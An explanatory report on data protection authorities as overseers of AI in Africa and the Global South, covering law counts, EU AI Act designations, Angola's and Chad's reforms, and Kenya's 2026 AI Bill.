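# Data protection authorities as overseers of artificial intelligence in Africa and the Global South

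## What data protection authorities are and why they come up in AI oversight

A data protection authority (DPA), also called a privacy regulator, is the public body that enforces a country's law on personal data. Most African countries have one, as do many other countries in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer and middle-income states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Few of these countries have a regulator for artificial intelligence. So when a lender starts using software to score applicants, or a city installs facial recognition cameras, the law the DPA enforces is often the only one that clearly covers what the software does with people's information. Whether this makes the DPA a suitable overseer of AI is disputed, and African governments are taking different approaches.

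### The basic terms

Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Names, phone numbers, fingerprints and repayment histories all count if someone could work out whose they are. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it carries the main legal duties. If a bank hires a software firm to score its customers, the bank remains the controller, and the firm is a processor because it acts on the bank's instructions.

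Most data protection laws share a few principles, which a lending app can illustrate. The lender needs a lawful basis for using personal data, such as the borrower's consent or the need to carry out the loan contract. If it collects phone contacts to check identity, purpose limitation bars it from using them to shame a late payer in front of relatives. Data minimisation bars it from copying the whole contact list if two references would do. Fairness rules out uses that expose borrowers to unjustified harm or bias, and security requires the lender to protect the data from theft and leaks. According to Ambrock's *Data Protection in Tanzania's Digital Jungle*, Tanzania's statute allows an organisation to collect personal data only if the collection is necessary, serves a lawful purpose and involves no unlawful means.

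DPAs put these principles into practice by issuing guidance, keeping registers of controllers, investigating complaints and imposing sanctions, according to *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025). The paper reviews the 20 African laws that were available in English in March 2024 and finds that every one requires a dedicated authority and binds both government and private business. Nigeria and South Africa set up independent bodies, while Eswatini, Rwanda and Zimbabwe gave the role to existing agencies, in Zimbabwe's case the telecommunications regulator.

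### How the laws spread

Cape Verde passed Africa's first data protection law in 2001, modelled on Portugal's. France helped francophone countries draft theirs, and in 2007 Burkina Faso became the first African country to establish an authority, as Raji and colleagues recount. Trade with Europe gave governments another motive. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive restricted transfers of Europeans' data to countries without adequate protection, so countries that wanted the business of processing that data had reason to comply. The clearest example is Mauritius, whose 2004 law followed the Directive closely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa’s Data Protection Reforms* describes how the country amended the law twice to improve its chances of formal recognition by the European Commission, with its outsourcing industry in mind. A statute can have little effect by itself, however.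 Seychelles passed one in 2002, never brought it into force, and replaced it in 2023.

Countries adopted data protection laws faster after 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive. AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Changed the Narrative*, a second-hand roundup, counts roughly 20 countries with such laws in 2017 and 36 in 2023. Many of the newer laws follow the GDPR's structure and use some of its wording. Ambrock notes that Tanzania's High Court regularly consults EU case law to interpret the national act.

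Scholars disagree about how foreign the idea of privacy is to Africa. According to Raji and colleagues, Alex Makulilo argues that it was a Western import at odds with communal values such as ubuntu, and notes that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights omits it. Yilma and Jimoh reply that African societies had their own privacy norms. Jimoh cites Yoruba family compounds, which grouped relatives around a common area but kept each household's space separate. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since a society can value privacy for centuries and still copy its privacy law from Portugal or the European Union.

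### How many countries have a law and an authority

*Data Governance Across Africa*, a dashboard from CIPIT, the technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, provides the newest first-hand count. As updated in April 2026, it lists 44 countries with a data protection law and 37 with an operational authority. In August 2021, Open Government Partnership's *Data Protection in Africa* found laws in force in only 52 per cent of African countries.

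CIPIT's figures need some care. It covers 54 countries and counts seven without a general law, which leaves three that it counts neither as having such a law nor as lacking one. It also describes "a further 17" as lacking fully operational enforcement bodies, but 17 is 54 minus 37, so that figure must include the countries with no law.

Other published counts range from 39 laws and 33 authorities to 44 laws and 38 authorities. Dorcas Tsebee and Ridwan Oloyede, writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), give the lower figures, and the AlgeriaTech roundup gives the higher ones for 2024–2025.

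Most of the gap between the counts of laws comes from their different dates. Tsebee and Oloyede both work at Tech Hive Advisory, a consultancy that publishes a running tally, so its later figures can reasonably be treated as a continuation of theirs. The firm counted 40 laws for December 2024 in its January and February 2025 newsletter. A year later, it counted "about 45" in Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026), after Burundi's National Assembly adopted a law on 15 January. Raji (2026) counts 44 for December 2025 in *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa*, which is consistent with the firm's figures.

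| Date of count | Laws | Authorities | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 38 | not counted | Raji and colleagues |
| April 2024 or later | 39 | 33 "established or designated" | IAPP |
| 2024–2025 | 44 | 38 operational | AlgeriaTech |
| December 2025 | 44 | not counted | Raji |
| January 2026 | about 45 | not counted | Tech Hive Advisory |
| April 2026 | 44 | 37 operational | CIPIT |

The remaining differences between counts come from definitions. Some countries have put their data rules inside a broader digital code, and counters treat these codes inconsistently. In January 2026 the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative credited Djibouti with a law, although Djibouti's rules are part of such a code. Yet it listed the Democratic Republic of Congo among countries without robust legislation, according to TechEconomy's *Paradigm Initiative Calls Out African Countries Yet to Enact Data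 Protection Laws* (2026). Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* reports that the Congolese Digital Code requires prior authorisation for sensitive data, video surveillance and large-scale profiling.

Authorities are even harder to count, because a law can provide for one that is never set up. Comoros passed its law in 2021 but had still not set up its authority, according to Tech Hive's issue for May and June 2025. An authority can also come before the law. The firm's newsletter for early 2026 refers to a DPA in Mozambique but lists the country's law as still in progress.

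Two events since April have changed the totals. Liberia's president signed a Data Protection Act, as allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reported on 21 August. In Niger, a decree of 8 June abolished the data protection authority together with the water and transport regulators, according to Nigerdiaspora's *Réorganisation de l'État*. Tech Hive Advisory adds that the authority's duties passed to the justice and interior ministries. Niger still has its data protection law, but the interior ministry, which is in charge of public security, now helps to police the state's use of personal data. By CIPIT's method of counting, there are now 45 laws, and 36 working authorities if Niger's was among the earlier 37. Sierra Leone may be the next country to pass a law. Its bill was still before Parliament on 25 November, according to Kamuskay's *Sierra Leone Data Protection Bill Risks Weakening Access to Information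 Rights* (2026).

### Why AI leads back to these authorities

Many AI systems learn from personal data, and many then sort, score or identify the people those data describe, which is enough to bring them under data protection law. Some of the law's safeguards are also especially relevant to AI. Of the 39 African laws in the IAPP article, 32 name fairness as a principle and 35 give people a right concerning automated decisions, which are decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a system makes without meaningful human involvement.

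DPAs also came up in AI oversight because, for some years, there was no alternative. Brookings (2024) found that seven African countries had drafted an AI strategy and none had formal AI regulation, and it recommended data governance as a "viable pathway" towards regulating AI. Some DPAs were already regulating uses of AI. Morocco's DPA imposed a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, and Senegal's refused a company permission to monitor its staff with the technology in 2023. Tsebee and Oloyede concluded that DPAs were on the way to becoming "proxy regulators" of AI.

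Those cases all concern deployed systems, meaning AI already in use on people. In mid-2026 Kenya's High Court suspended an AI-assisted teleradiology platform, a service for reading medical scans remotely, over alleged breaches of health and data protection law. In such a case, an overseer can reach the operator, hear complaints from patients, and examine a particular use. It can ask whether the clinic had a lawful basis to share the scans and whether a doctor checked the result.

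Overseeing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is different because the overseer has to deal with the developer, perhaps before anyone has put the model to a particular use. Some of the dangers also have little to do with personal data. A model could help an attacker break into a power company's network without processing any customer's record. In the European Union, for example, the European Commission gained new powers over providers of general-purpose models in August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, as Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes.

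The two kinds of oversight can apply to the same product. A Ghanaian insurer might build a claims assistant on a California company's model, and either company could be at fault for a bad decision. A regulator that can question only the insurer will sometimes be unable to question the company at fault.

### Five tasks for any overseer

Whoever oversees AI, of either kind, must be able to do five things. Data protection law already goes some way towards each.

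1. Learn that a system exists. All 20 laws in the study by Raji and colleagues require controllers to register with the DPA or notify it before they process data. This yields a list of organisations, but a bank can appear on it without anyone at the DPA knowing that a model chooses its borrowers.

2. Inspect it. The overseer needs documents and data, and sometimes the running system itself. Seychelles' old law tied inspection to warrants. Its 2023 act lets the Information Commission audit and inspect independently, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

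3. Judge its risk. Data protection laws rely here on the impact assessment, a written analysis that the controller must make before risky processing starts. Botswana had no such requirement until its 2024 act. Someone at the regulator still has to be able to tell a good assessment from a bad one, and for a frontier model the analysis would have to cover what the model can do as well as whose data it uses.

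4. Stop it or change it. The usual tool is an enforcement notice, a binding order to do something or to stop doing it. Kenya's DPA showed in 2023 that a privacy regulator can halt a large foreign project when it suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity. Ordering a change to a model's behaviour takes more technical knowledge than ordering a halt.

5. Make a penalty stick. A fine has to survive appeal, and the offender has to pay it. Seventeen of the 20 laws provide for administrative sanctions, which a DPA can impose without a court, whereas Zimbabwe's regulator must go before a judge. Eleven of the 20 claim to reach organisations abroad, though that claim does not by itself collect money from a company with no office or bank account in the country.

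### Who should do the work

Some argue that DPAs should oversee AI, with amendments where their laws fall short. Angola has moved in this direction. In March 2025, its DPA opened a consultation on a revised data protection law with a section on AI. Others want a separate AI authority, and Mozambique, Rwanda and Tanzania were all setting up dedicated bodies by mid-2026. A third group would share oversight between the DPA and other regulators, such as central banks and telecommunications authorities. Tsebee and Oloyede, who describe DPAs as proxy regulators, also urge them to work with competition, consumer protection and human rights bodies.

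The choice depends partly on whether legal powers over personal data cover most of the harm that AI does. If they do, a second regulator adds cost and confusion, but if they miss much of it, someone else has to fill the gap. The choice also depends on whether DPAs have the staff, money and independence for a larger job, and whether a new body would have more of these or would compete for the same few specialists. If regulators share the job, they may disagree about who should act when each thinks a case belongs to the other. For frontier models, it is unclear whether any single African regulator, old or new, could compel a developer on another continent to answer its questions.

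## The case for giving AI oversight to data protection authorities

People who want data protection authorities (DPAs) to oversee AI start from the fact that these authorities already exist. A DPA already has legal powers and a complaints desk, whereas a new AI regulator needs a statute, a budget and probably several years. *More Speed, Less Haste* (McDougall, 2023) makes this argument in detail for the United Kingdom, proposing that the country expand its DPA, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), instead of building an AI regulator. McDougall is a former deputy commissioner of the ICO.

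### Speed, cost and the trouble with defining AI

Much of McDougall's case concerns how long a country would wait for a new AI authority to become effective, since it must first pass a law and the regulator must then learn the job. The British government had been considering laws on online harms and digital competition for at least four years, and Parliament had passed neither when the article went to press. After the GDPR took effect, most European DPAs needed about 18 months to learn their new role. McDougall also expects extra funding for the ICO to cost a fraction of what a new regulator would, but gives no figure for either.

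A separate AI law also has to define AI, and that definition determines who is protected. McDougall's example is Idaho, where the state health department cut people's support under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The department refused to explain the cuts, saying the software it used contained trade secrets. The American Civil Liberties Union sued and won, and the software turned out to be a badly built Excel spreadsheet that relied on incomplete historical data. Lawyers could have argued that a spreadsheet is not AI. That argument would not help a controller under data protection law, where duties depend on the use of personal data, whatever the technique.

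Giving AI oversight to DPAs appeals to companies because they would deal with one regulator. A bank that already sends its impact assessments to the DPA would discuss its credit model with the same officials, under rules it partly knows.

This case depends on McDougall's claim that the large majority of the AI uses that worry legislators directly harm individuals through their data. Members of the European Parliament had proposed bans on remote biometric identification in public places, predictive policing and emotion recognition, for instance, and DPAs had already handled cases on all three. The claim is plausible for deployed systems and much less so for frontier models. McDougall concedes that the GDPR has other gaps. It does not address harm to society or the environment, and it works poorly when the victim is a group rather than an individual. Using its fairness principle to police biased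 training data might stretch that principle too far. McDougall would fill the gaps with amendments and give the ICO more money and technical staff.

### What European regulators asked for

The AI Act gave DPAs an opportunity to ask for the role of overseeing AI. It requires every EU member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems on the market comply with the Act. These authorities have powers that data protection laws do not always give. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists such powers, including remote monitoring and access to a provider's data sets and source code.

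In its Statement 3/2024, issued in July 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national DPAs, recommended that governments choose their DPAs as market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, credit and policing. It also wanted DPAs to be the single point of contact for the public and for other countries. According to Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, the Board's reasons were that DPAs are independent, have the legal and technical skills, and have experience with related matters. The Board called DPAs "indispensable actors" in the safe deployment of AI (quoted in Longinidou, *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?*). Longinidou finds the roles of DPA and market surveillance authority similar but sees risks in combining them, because DPAs already have too many duties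 for their resources and the line between the GDPR and the AI Act could blur.

The Board was recommending more power for its own members, so its praise of their skills deserves some skepticism. Its point about independence is stronger. Police forces, border agencies and welfare offices are among the heaviest users of AI that can hurt people, and a regulator that answers to one minister would find it hard to stop another minister's project.

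Legislators did what the Board wanted for the EU's own institutions. The AI Act made the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), already the DPA for bodies such as the Commission and Europol, their market surveillance authority as well. Wiewiórowski (2026), the head of the EDPS, described this double role in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament on 4 March. The EDPS checks the AI systems that EU institutions use and carries out the assessments that certain biometric and emotion recognition systems need. It remains the institutions' DPA, and as an EU body it must comply with the AI Act itself.

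According to Wiewiórowski, DPAs were regulating AI through guidance and enforcement before the EU AI Act existed. They keep those powers whatever role a government gives them under the Act. A DPA can therefore investigate a chatbot that uses personal data even if the Act does not class it as high-risk.

The speech is also good evidence of what combining AI oversight with data protection requires. The EDPS set up an AI unit organisationally independent of its data protection staff, moved officers over from other units, and recruited more with budget help from the European Parliament. It was also considering new rules of procedure so that the two sides could cooperate without breaching confidentiality or weakening each other's independence. In effect, it built a second regulator inside the first. The new unit still starts with the institution's standing and contacts, but this saves less than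 the phrase "use the existing body" suggests.

The EDPS did not yet have much of a record in its new role either. It had mapped potentially high-risk systems using information that institutions volunteered. It had also asked them to report any AI practice that the Act prohibits, and they reported none. It was piloting supervised testing, partly to find out whether it had the technical capacity and staff to do this properly.

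### A permanent regulator or a stand-in

McDougall and the Board both argue that governments should formally give DPAs the job of regulating AI, though the Board asked for this only for high-risk systems. A weaker claim is that DPAs should use their existing powers until some other body exists.

Tsebee and Oloyede come closer to the weaker claim in their IAPP article on African authorities, since the "proxy regulator" they describe is a stand-in. Besides the bans and refusals in Morocco, Senegal and Kenya, they describe much advisory work. Senegal's DPA advised financial firms in 2018 on building data protection into AI and online banking. The Mauritian authority published a guide on health data and AI in 2020, and Côte d'Ivoire's began a study of AI, 5G and the metaverse in April 2024. Morocco's authority and eleven DPAs elsewhere sent a joint letter to large technology companies about data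 scraping, the mass copying of information from websites. Advice and studies are much easier to produce than binding decisions, and Tsebee and Oloyede warn that these authorities lack money and lack staff who understand AI.

The weaker claim is hard to dispute. A DPA that receives a complaint about a lender's scoring software has a duty to handle it, even if the country has no AI law yet. The claim is also compatible with creating an AI regulator later. Kenya's AI Bill would create a separate AI commissioner, but that alone would not stop the country's DPA from handling complaints about personal data.

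The two claims are easy to confuse, though. A government can cite the DPA's stopgap work as a reason not to legislate, and the DPA then becomes the permanent overseer without the wider powers or larger budget that people like McDougall think the job needs.

### The "backdoor" route

Some African governments are trying to supply those wider powers by writing AI rules into data protection law, because amending a law is usually simpler than writing a new one. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* attributes the word "backdoor" for this approach to analysts at the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy organisation with an office in Nairobi.

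Angola has the most detailed proposal. The draft revision of its 2011 law has several articles on AI and related practices, as the Future of Privacy Forum sets out:

- Article 23 covers credit. Lenders would need consent to process credit and solvency data, and would have to explain the algorithm and criteria behind a decision. An applicant whom a lender turns down because of a credit report could see the report and learn where it came from.
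- Article 33 gives people a right not to be subject to automated or semi-automated decisions with legal effects. The right falls away if the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented.
- Article 36 prohibits AI systems that compromise privacy, exploit vulnerabilities or profile people in a discriminatory way.
- Articles 37 and 38 let people demand an explanation, challenge the result and ask for a human to take part. Organisations would have to guard against discrimination and tell users about AI where its presence is not obvious.
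- Article 82 makes it a crime to scrape, copy or transfer personal data without consent or legal authority, with doubled penalties for financial gain or sensitive data.

Most African laws deal with automated decisions in a provision that closely follows the GDPR's. Angola's draft is wider in one respect, because "semi-automated" could cover a loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends. The exceptions narrow this somewhat, since a lender can often argue that scoring is necessary for the loan contract. Article 82 does not mention AI, but it could matter well beyond lending because developers commonly train large models on text and images scraped from the web.

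A July 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa found consistent bias against small firms led by women, TechCabal reports. One large Nigerian lender's training data led to a 23 per cent lower approval rate for women, although women had the better repayment record. Data protection law fits such cases well because the algorithm uses applicants' personal data and the person harmed is identifiable.

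Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026) reports a different approach in Chad, where the Senate adopted a bill adding AI systems to the DPA's remit, together with video surveillance, drones, social networks and digital platforms. The bill also covers cybersecurity, cybercrime, electronic transactions and protection of the "national information space". An authority with that remit would be partly a security agency. Its officials might have to protect people from facial recognition in one case and rely on surveillance footage in the next, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that DPAs are the natural guardians of individual rights.

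Neither text appears to have become law by early December 2026. TechCabal, writing after March, still described Angola's law as under revision, and the Senate vote is the last recorded step for Chad's bill.

Other countries are using milder versions of the same method. Ghana's 2025 bill would require automated decisions to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight, whereas the 2012 act only required organisations to notify people of them. Nigeria's DPA has said it will also judge compliance with AI-related duties from the audit reports that controllers already submit. Tech Hive Advisory observes that this takes the audits beyond their original statutory purpose. A company might well challenge the legal basis for the extra duties in court.

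TechCabal presents the backdoor as the defining feature of a second wave of African digital reform, but in the Future of Privacy Forum's own survey of seven countries, AI is the main reason for reform only in Angola. Ghana's bill covers AI as one of several emerging technologies. Mauritius is mainly interested in its outsourcing industry, while Botswana and Seychelles were fixing laws that had not worked.

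Ghana's bill covers AI systems only insofar as they process personal data, and better drafting cannot fully remove this limit from any rule that depends on personal data. If legislators drop that condition to cover more, the statute begins to lose its focus on data protection. Nigerian civil society groups made this complaint about a bill that would use the data protection act to make social media companies open local offices.

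### How European governments answered

European governments had to decide whether to give their DPAs a role under the AI Act, but Article 74(8) limits their choice for some high-risk systems. It covers AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for those purposes. The state itself is likely to be using the AI in these areas. For these systems, a government must appoint either its DPA or another authority that meets the same legal conditions, which include independence from the government.

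Elsewhere, governments could choose freely. Pinto examined their plans from February to July 2025, using official websites, draft laws, press reports and legal blogs. Thirteen of the 27 member states had announced no authorities by 23 July, ten days before the deadline. Among the other 14, nine planned to make their DPA a market surveillance authority, but only one wanted it as the single point of contact. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland gave their DPAs no role under the Act.

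These numbers are uncertain because Bulgaria's plan came from a minor party, Germany's was an unofficial paper from before an election, and Pinto relied on machine translation for many documents. The figure of nine is also a poor guide to how much work each DPA would get, because some countries planned as many as 13 market surveillance authorities.

In Germany, according to Pinto, a later government draft said that DPAs focus primarily on fundamental rights, and gave removing supposed barriers to innovation as a reason to choose another regulator. The German DPAs called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". Wiewiórowski says most governments did not copy the EDPS model because of the scope of the market. A national authority has to watch everyone who sells AI in the country, while the EDPS supervises a known set of public bodies.

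By 17 June 2026, nine member states had designated both authorities the Act requires, according to a table kept by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. None chose its DPA as the single point of contact. Four chose a communications regulator and two chose a government minister. Germany has since given the main role to its Federal Network Agency under a law in force from 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.

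| Country | Lead or coordinating authority | Role of the DPA | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | One of three market surveillance authorities | In law since August 2025 |
| Malta | Digital Innovation Authority | A market surveillance authority | Designated |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | None in the 2025 plan | In law since October 2025 |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | None in the 2025 plan | In law since July 2026 |
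| Luxembourg | The DPA | Lead authority | Bill, June 2026 |
| Netherlands | The DPA and the digital infrastructure inspectorate | Joint coordinator | Draft, June 2026 |
| Slovakia | Office for Digital Integrity | Supervises some sectors | Draft, June 2026 |

*Sources: Future of Life Institute; Pinto for the 2025 plans; Telecompaper for Germany.*

Reports on Denmark conflict. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper article of 6 August, states that the country had not yet named a national supervisor a year after the law in the table took effect. The article covers new transparency rules for chatbots and manipulated images, so it may mean only that those rules had no supervisor.

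The Dutch plan is also hard to classify. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) counted 72 bodies with AI Act duties across 30 European countries in September. Cabas Arráiz put the Netherlands among the countries with one central authority, the DPA, but the draft law in the Future of Life Institute's table has ten authorities.

On the whole, European governments rejected the strong claim. But they had alternatives that many African governments lack, including well-staffed product safety and communications regulators, and they were choosing a body to enforce an existing AI law. Their choices are also not evidence about who should oversee frontier models, because, as *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains, the Act leaves general-purpose models to the European Commission.

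The new authorities will also have less to enforce for a while. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI for hiring, credit and law enforcement. The duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices were postponed to 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its transparency duties kept their start date of 2 August 2026, according to COBALT. If a bank's software refuses a European a loan, the GDPR remains the more useful law until the end of 2027, and the DPA still handles the complaint.

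## The case for a separate AI authority

European governments that did not give their DPAs the lead role mostly chose other existing regulators. African governments have fewer such bodies to choose from, so the alternative to the DPA is often a new authority. Critics of giving DPAs the job have two main complaints. One is that a DPA's powers are too narrow, since AI can do serious harm without using anyone's personal data. The other is that a DPA is too strict, because its officials have to protect privacy and have little reason to care about anything else. The first complaint is an argument for a regulator with wider powers, and the second for one that would sometimes allow what a DPA would forbid.

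### Harms outside data protection law

In a March 2026 interview reported by The Standard, Senator Karen Nyamu, the sponsor of Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, said the Bill would close gaps in the country's data protection and information technology laws, whose drafters had not foreseen what AI would do.

*The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi (Latif, 2026), describes several such gaps. An attacker can make a chatbot misbehave by feeding it carefully worded text, without breaking into any computer, and Kenya's 2018 cybercrime law was not written with such attacks in mind. Data centres use large amounts of electricity and water, and employers may replace workers with software. None of these problems has to involve personal data. Oraro, a Kenyan law firm, adds that AI can harm businesses. If a model wrongly marks a supplier as a fraud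 risk, the supplier has no rights under Kenya's Data Protection Act, because the Act protects only natural persons.

Latif's main example, Kenyan mobile lending, is different. Lenders score borrowers on their transactions, behaviour, social networks and phone metadata. All of this is personal data when it concerns an identifiable borrower, so the country's DPA, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, already has authority over it. But the 2019 Data Protection Act suits the technology badly. Developers typically train models on data collected for another purpose, which conflicts with purpose limitation, and the models then infer things that borrowers never disclosed. Parliament could deal with that by amending the Act, whereas making a privacy office responsible for data centres' water use would be much odder.

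The case for a separate authority rests on DPAs' limited skills as well as their narrow powers. A DPA's lawyers know when consent is valid, but testing whether a diagnostic model misses more tumours in some patients than in others takes statisticians and clinicians. A new authority would also need to recruit them. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a drain of AI specialists from poorer countries to a few technology hubs, where large companies offer pay and equipment that local organisations cannot match. An AI authority in Nairobi would probably compete with the DPA for the specialists who stayed. It would add expertise only if it could offer better pay or more attractive work, which a new statute does not guarantee.

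### "Privacy myopia"

The complaint about strictness comes mainly from Europe. In *The Digital Omnibus Won’t Work Without Enforcement Reform*, Barczentewicz calls European DPAs "single-issue campaigners". The post accompanied comments for ICLE, a law and economics think tank, on the European Commission's plan to amend the GDPR, which is separate from the amendments to the AI Act. Barczentewicz argues that DPAs can impose fines of hundreds of millions of euros, yet no one effectively makes them weigh the effects of their decisions on innovation, free expression, public health or economic security. Barczentewicz blames this arrangement, rather than the staff, for "privacy myopia", the habit of treating data protection as the only goal.

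Barczentewicz acknowledges that the GDPR requires some balancing. A company may use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the individual's rights do not outweigh. The complaint is that nobody outside the privacy world checks how DPAs strike this balance. In one case the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's DPA to raise a proposed fine on WhatsApp from about €30 million to €225 million. WhatsApp sued in 2021, but the EU's highest court did not confirm until February 2026 that a company may challenge such a decision.

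Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, also thinks that European data protection is holding back AI, but blames how authorities apply the GDPR rather than the regulation itself. As evidence, Arnal compares the EU with the United Kingdom, which has broadly the same rules. In May 2024 Meta told users that it would train its Llama model on their Facebook and Instagram posts, relying on legitimate interest and letting people opt out. It paused the plan in both the EU and the UK after regulators raised concerns. In September, after talks with the British DPA, Meta announced that it would go ahead in the UK. The European Data Protection Board did not publish an opinion until 17 December, and national DPAs still had to apply it case by case. Arnal counts 46 authorities that could each read the law differently, including 16 in the German states.

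The British decision was quicker but not necessarily better, since the UK's DPA never formally approved Meta's plan and left the company to show that it was complying. Arnal and Barczentewicz also disagree about the Board's December opinion. Arnal finds it reasonable and well argued, while Barczentewicz objects that a company could follow all of its recommendations and still have no assurance that it was complying with the law.

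Their remedies also conflict, and neither would create an AI authority. Arnal would give the Board more staff and make its rulings binding on national DPAs. Barczentewicz would take power away from the Board. DPAs would still investigate, but an independent tribunal that included economists and generalist judges would decide major cross-border cases. The tribunal would have to explain how it had balanced privacy against other interests, and it would review the Board's guidelines before they became final.

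Neither diagnosis transfers easily to Africa. A country with one national DPA does not have Arnal's problem of 46 interpretations, and no continental board can order an African DPA to multiply a fine. Barczentewicz also points to a remedy that needs no new institution. A 2025 British law now requires the Information Commissioner to consider innovation, competition, crime prevention and public security when protecting personal data, to consult other regulators, and to report to Parliament every year. An African parliament worried about an overzealous DPA could copy those clauses.

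A separate AI authority would do little to make oversight less strict unless the law also took powers away from the DPA. Germany's government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, over the DPAs, partly to remove barriers to innovation. But the DPAs kept their powers under the GDPR, so a German employer that screens job applicants with AI will have to satisfy both regulators once the high-risk rules apply. Germany also avoided the delay of founding a regulator, because the agency already existed.

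### What Kenya's bill would create

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 sets out in detail what a separate African authority could look like. An earlier bill, from 2023, would have created a professional society for robotics and AI and required licences, but CIPIT notes that it did not progress. Parliament published the 2026 bill on 19 February. Two weeks earlier, iAfrica reported, the High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality.

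Clause 4 would establish the Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, a functionally independent office with its own legal personality. Under clause 5, the Public Service Commission, the state's recruitment body, would advertise the post, interview candidates openly and send the president three names in order of merit. The president would nominate a Commissioner, subject to Parliament's approval. Candidates would need a master's degree in a field such as computer science, law or ethics, ten years' relevant experience and ten years in management. Experience in data protection counts, so the first Commissioner could well come from the existing DPA.

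The executive could more easily control the Commissioner's removal. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) lists five grounds for it, including gross misconduct, bankruptcy and incompetence. The Public Service Commission would investigate a complaint and report to the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for information and communications technology. The president could then dismiss the Commissioner on the minister's recommendation, without a vote in Parliament. The minister would also issue the regulations, table the Office's budget and receive its annual report.

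Latif nevertheless regards the Office as insulated from political interference, mainly because it would be an independent state office rather than a ministry department. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya moves to create AI watchdog* stresses instead that the Bill would give broad powers to "a single presidential appointee". The appointment procedure supports Latif's view, but the removal procedure is a weakness. "Incompetence" is a vague ground for removal, and the Cabinet could apply it to a Commissioner who had just stopped a ministry's facial recognition project.

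The Office's powers under clause 11 resemble those of a strong DPA. Its officers could enter premises on reasonable notice, inspect systems and data, demand documents, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose administrative fines. The Office would also set up the mechanism for appeals against its own decisions. Beyond enforcement, clause 10 would have the Office run test environments for new products, teach the public about AI, study job losses and promote fair access to AI infrastructure. This partly answers the worry about single-purpose regulators, since the Commissioner would have to promote AI as well as police it. But the same official would be in charge of helping a start-up test its product and of fining it later. Latif considers the funding clause, which relies mostly on parliamentary allocations and donations, entirely inadequate for so much work.

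Clause 25 sorts AI systems into four classes:

- Unacceptable risk covers systems that pose severe threats, which the Bill would prohibit.
- High risk covers systems used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment or public administration.
- Limited risk covers systems with moderate risks.
- Minimal risk covers systems with negligible risks.

The Kenyan text clearly resembles the EU's AI Act, but it leaves most of the content to later regulations, which the Cabinet Secretary would make on the Commissioner's advice. CIPIT criticises the lack of clear criteria. An app that tells farmers when to plant could be high-risk simply because it is used in agriculture, or it could fall outside the high-risk class if the regulations define that class more narrowly.

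Clause 26 would require a risk assessment and a human rights impact assessment before a high-risk system is deployed. Companies would have to make the system's decisions explainable and keep records of inputs, training data, outputs and performance for at least five years. Clause 27 would add a public register of high-risk systems, including those that county governments use. An overseer must first learn that a system exists, and the register would help with this more than a DPA's list of controllers does. However, a system would appear on the register only if someone had correctly classified it as high-risk.

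The criminal penalties have two levels.

| Maximum penalty | Offences |
|---|---|
| 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both | Deploying a prohibited system; deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment; breaking the conditions of a supervised test; omitting a workforce assessment; harmful misuse of AI in the public sector; harmful synthetic media made without the person's consent |
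| 1 million shillings, six months in prison, or both | Failing to make required disclosures; breaching ethical guidelines in a way that causes harm; obstructing the Office |

Directors who knew of an offence and did not take due care to prevent it would be guilty too. Five million shillings is trivial for a multinational, but two years in prison is a serious threat to the founder of a small Nairobi company.

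The drafting would also have caused trouble in court. The offences are in clause 35, but the penalties refer to offences under "section 34", which deals with public bodies. Clause 28 makes the "user" of a system responsible for giving people human review of automated decisions, yet clause 2 defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. Read literally, these two clauses could make a rejected borrower responsible for reviewing the lender's decision. Clause 22 mentions "the Data Commissioner" where it must mean the AI Commissioner, which suggests that the drafters adapted parts of the Data Protection Act.

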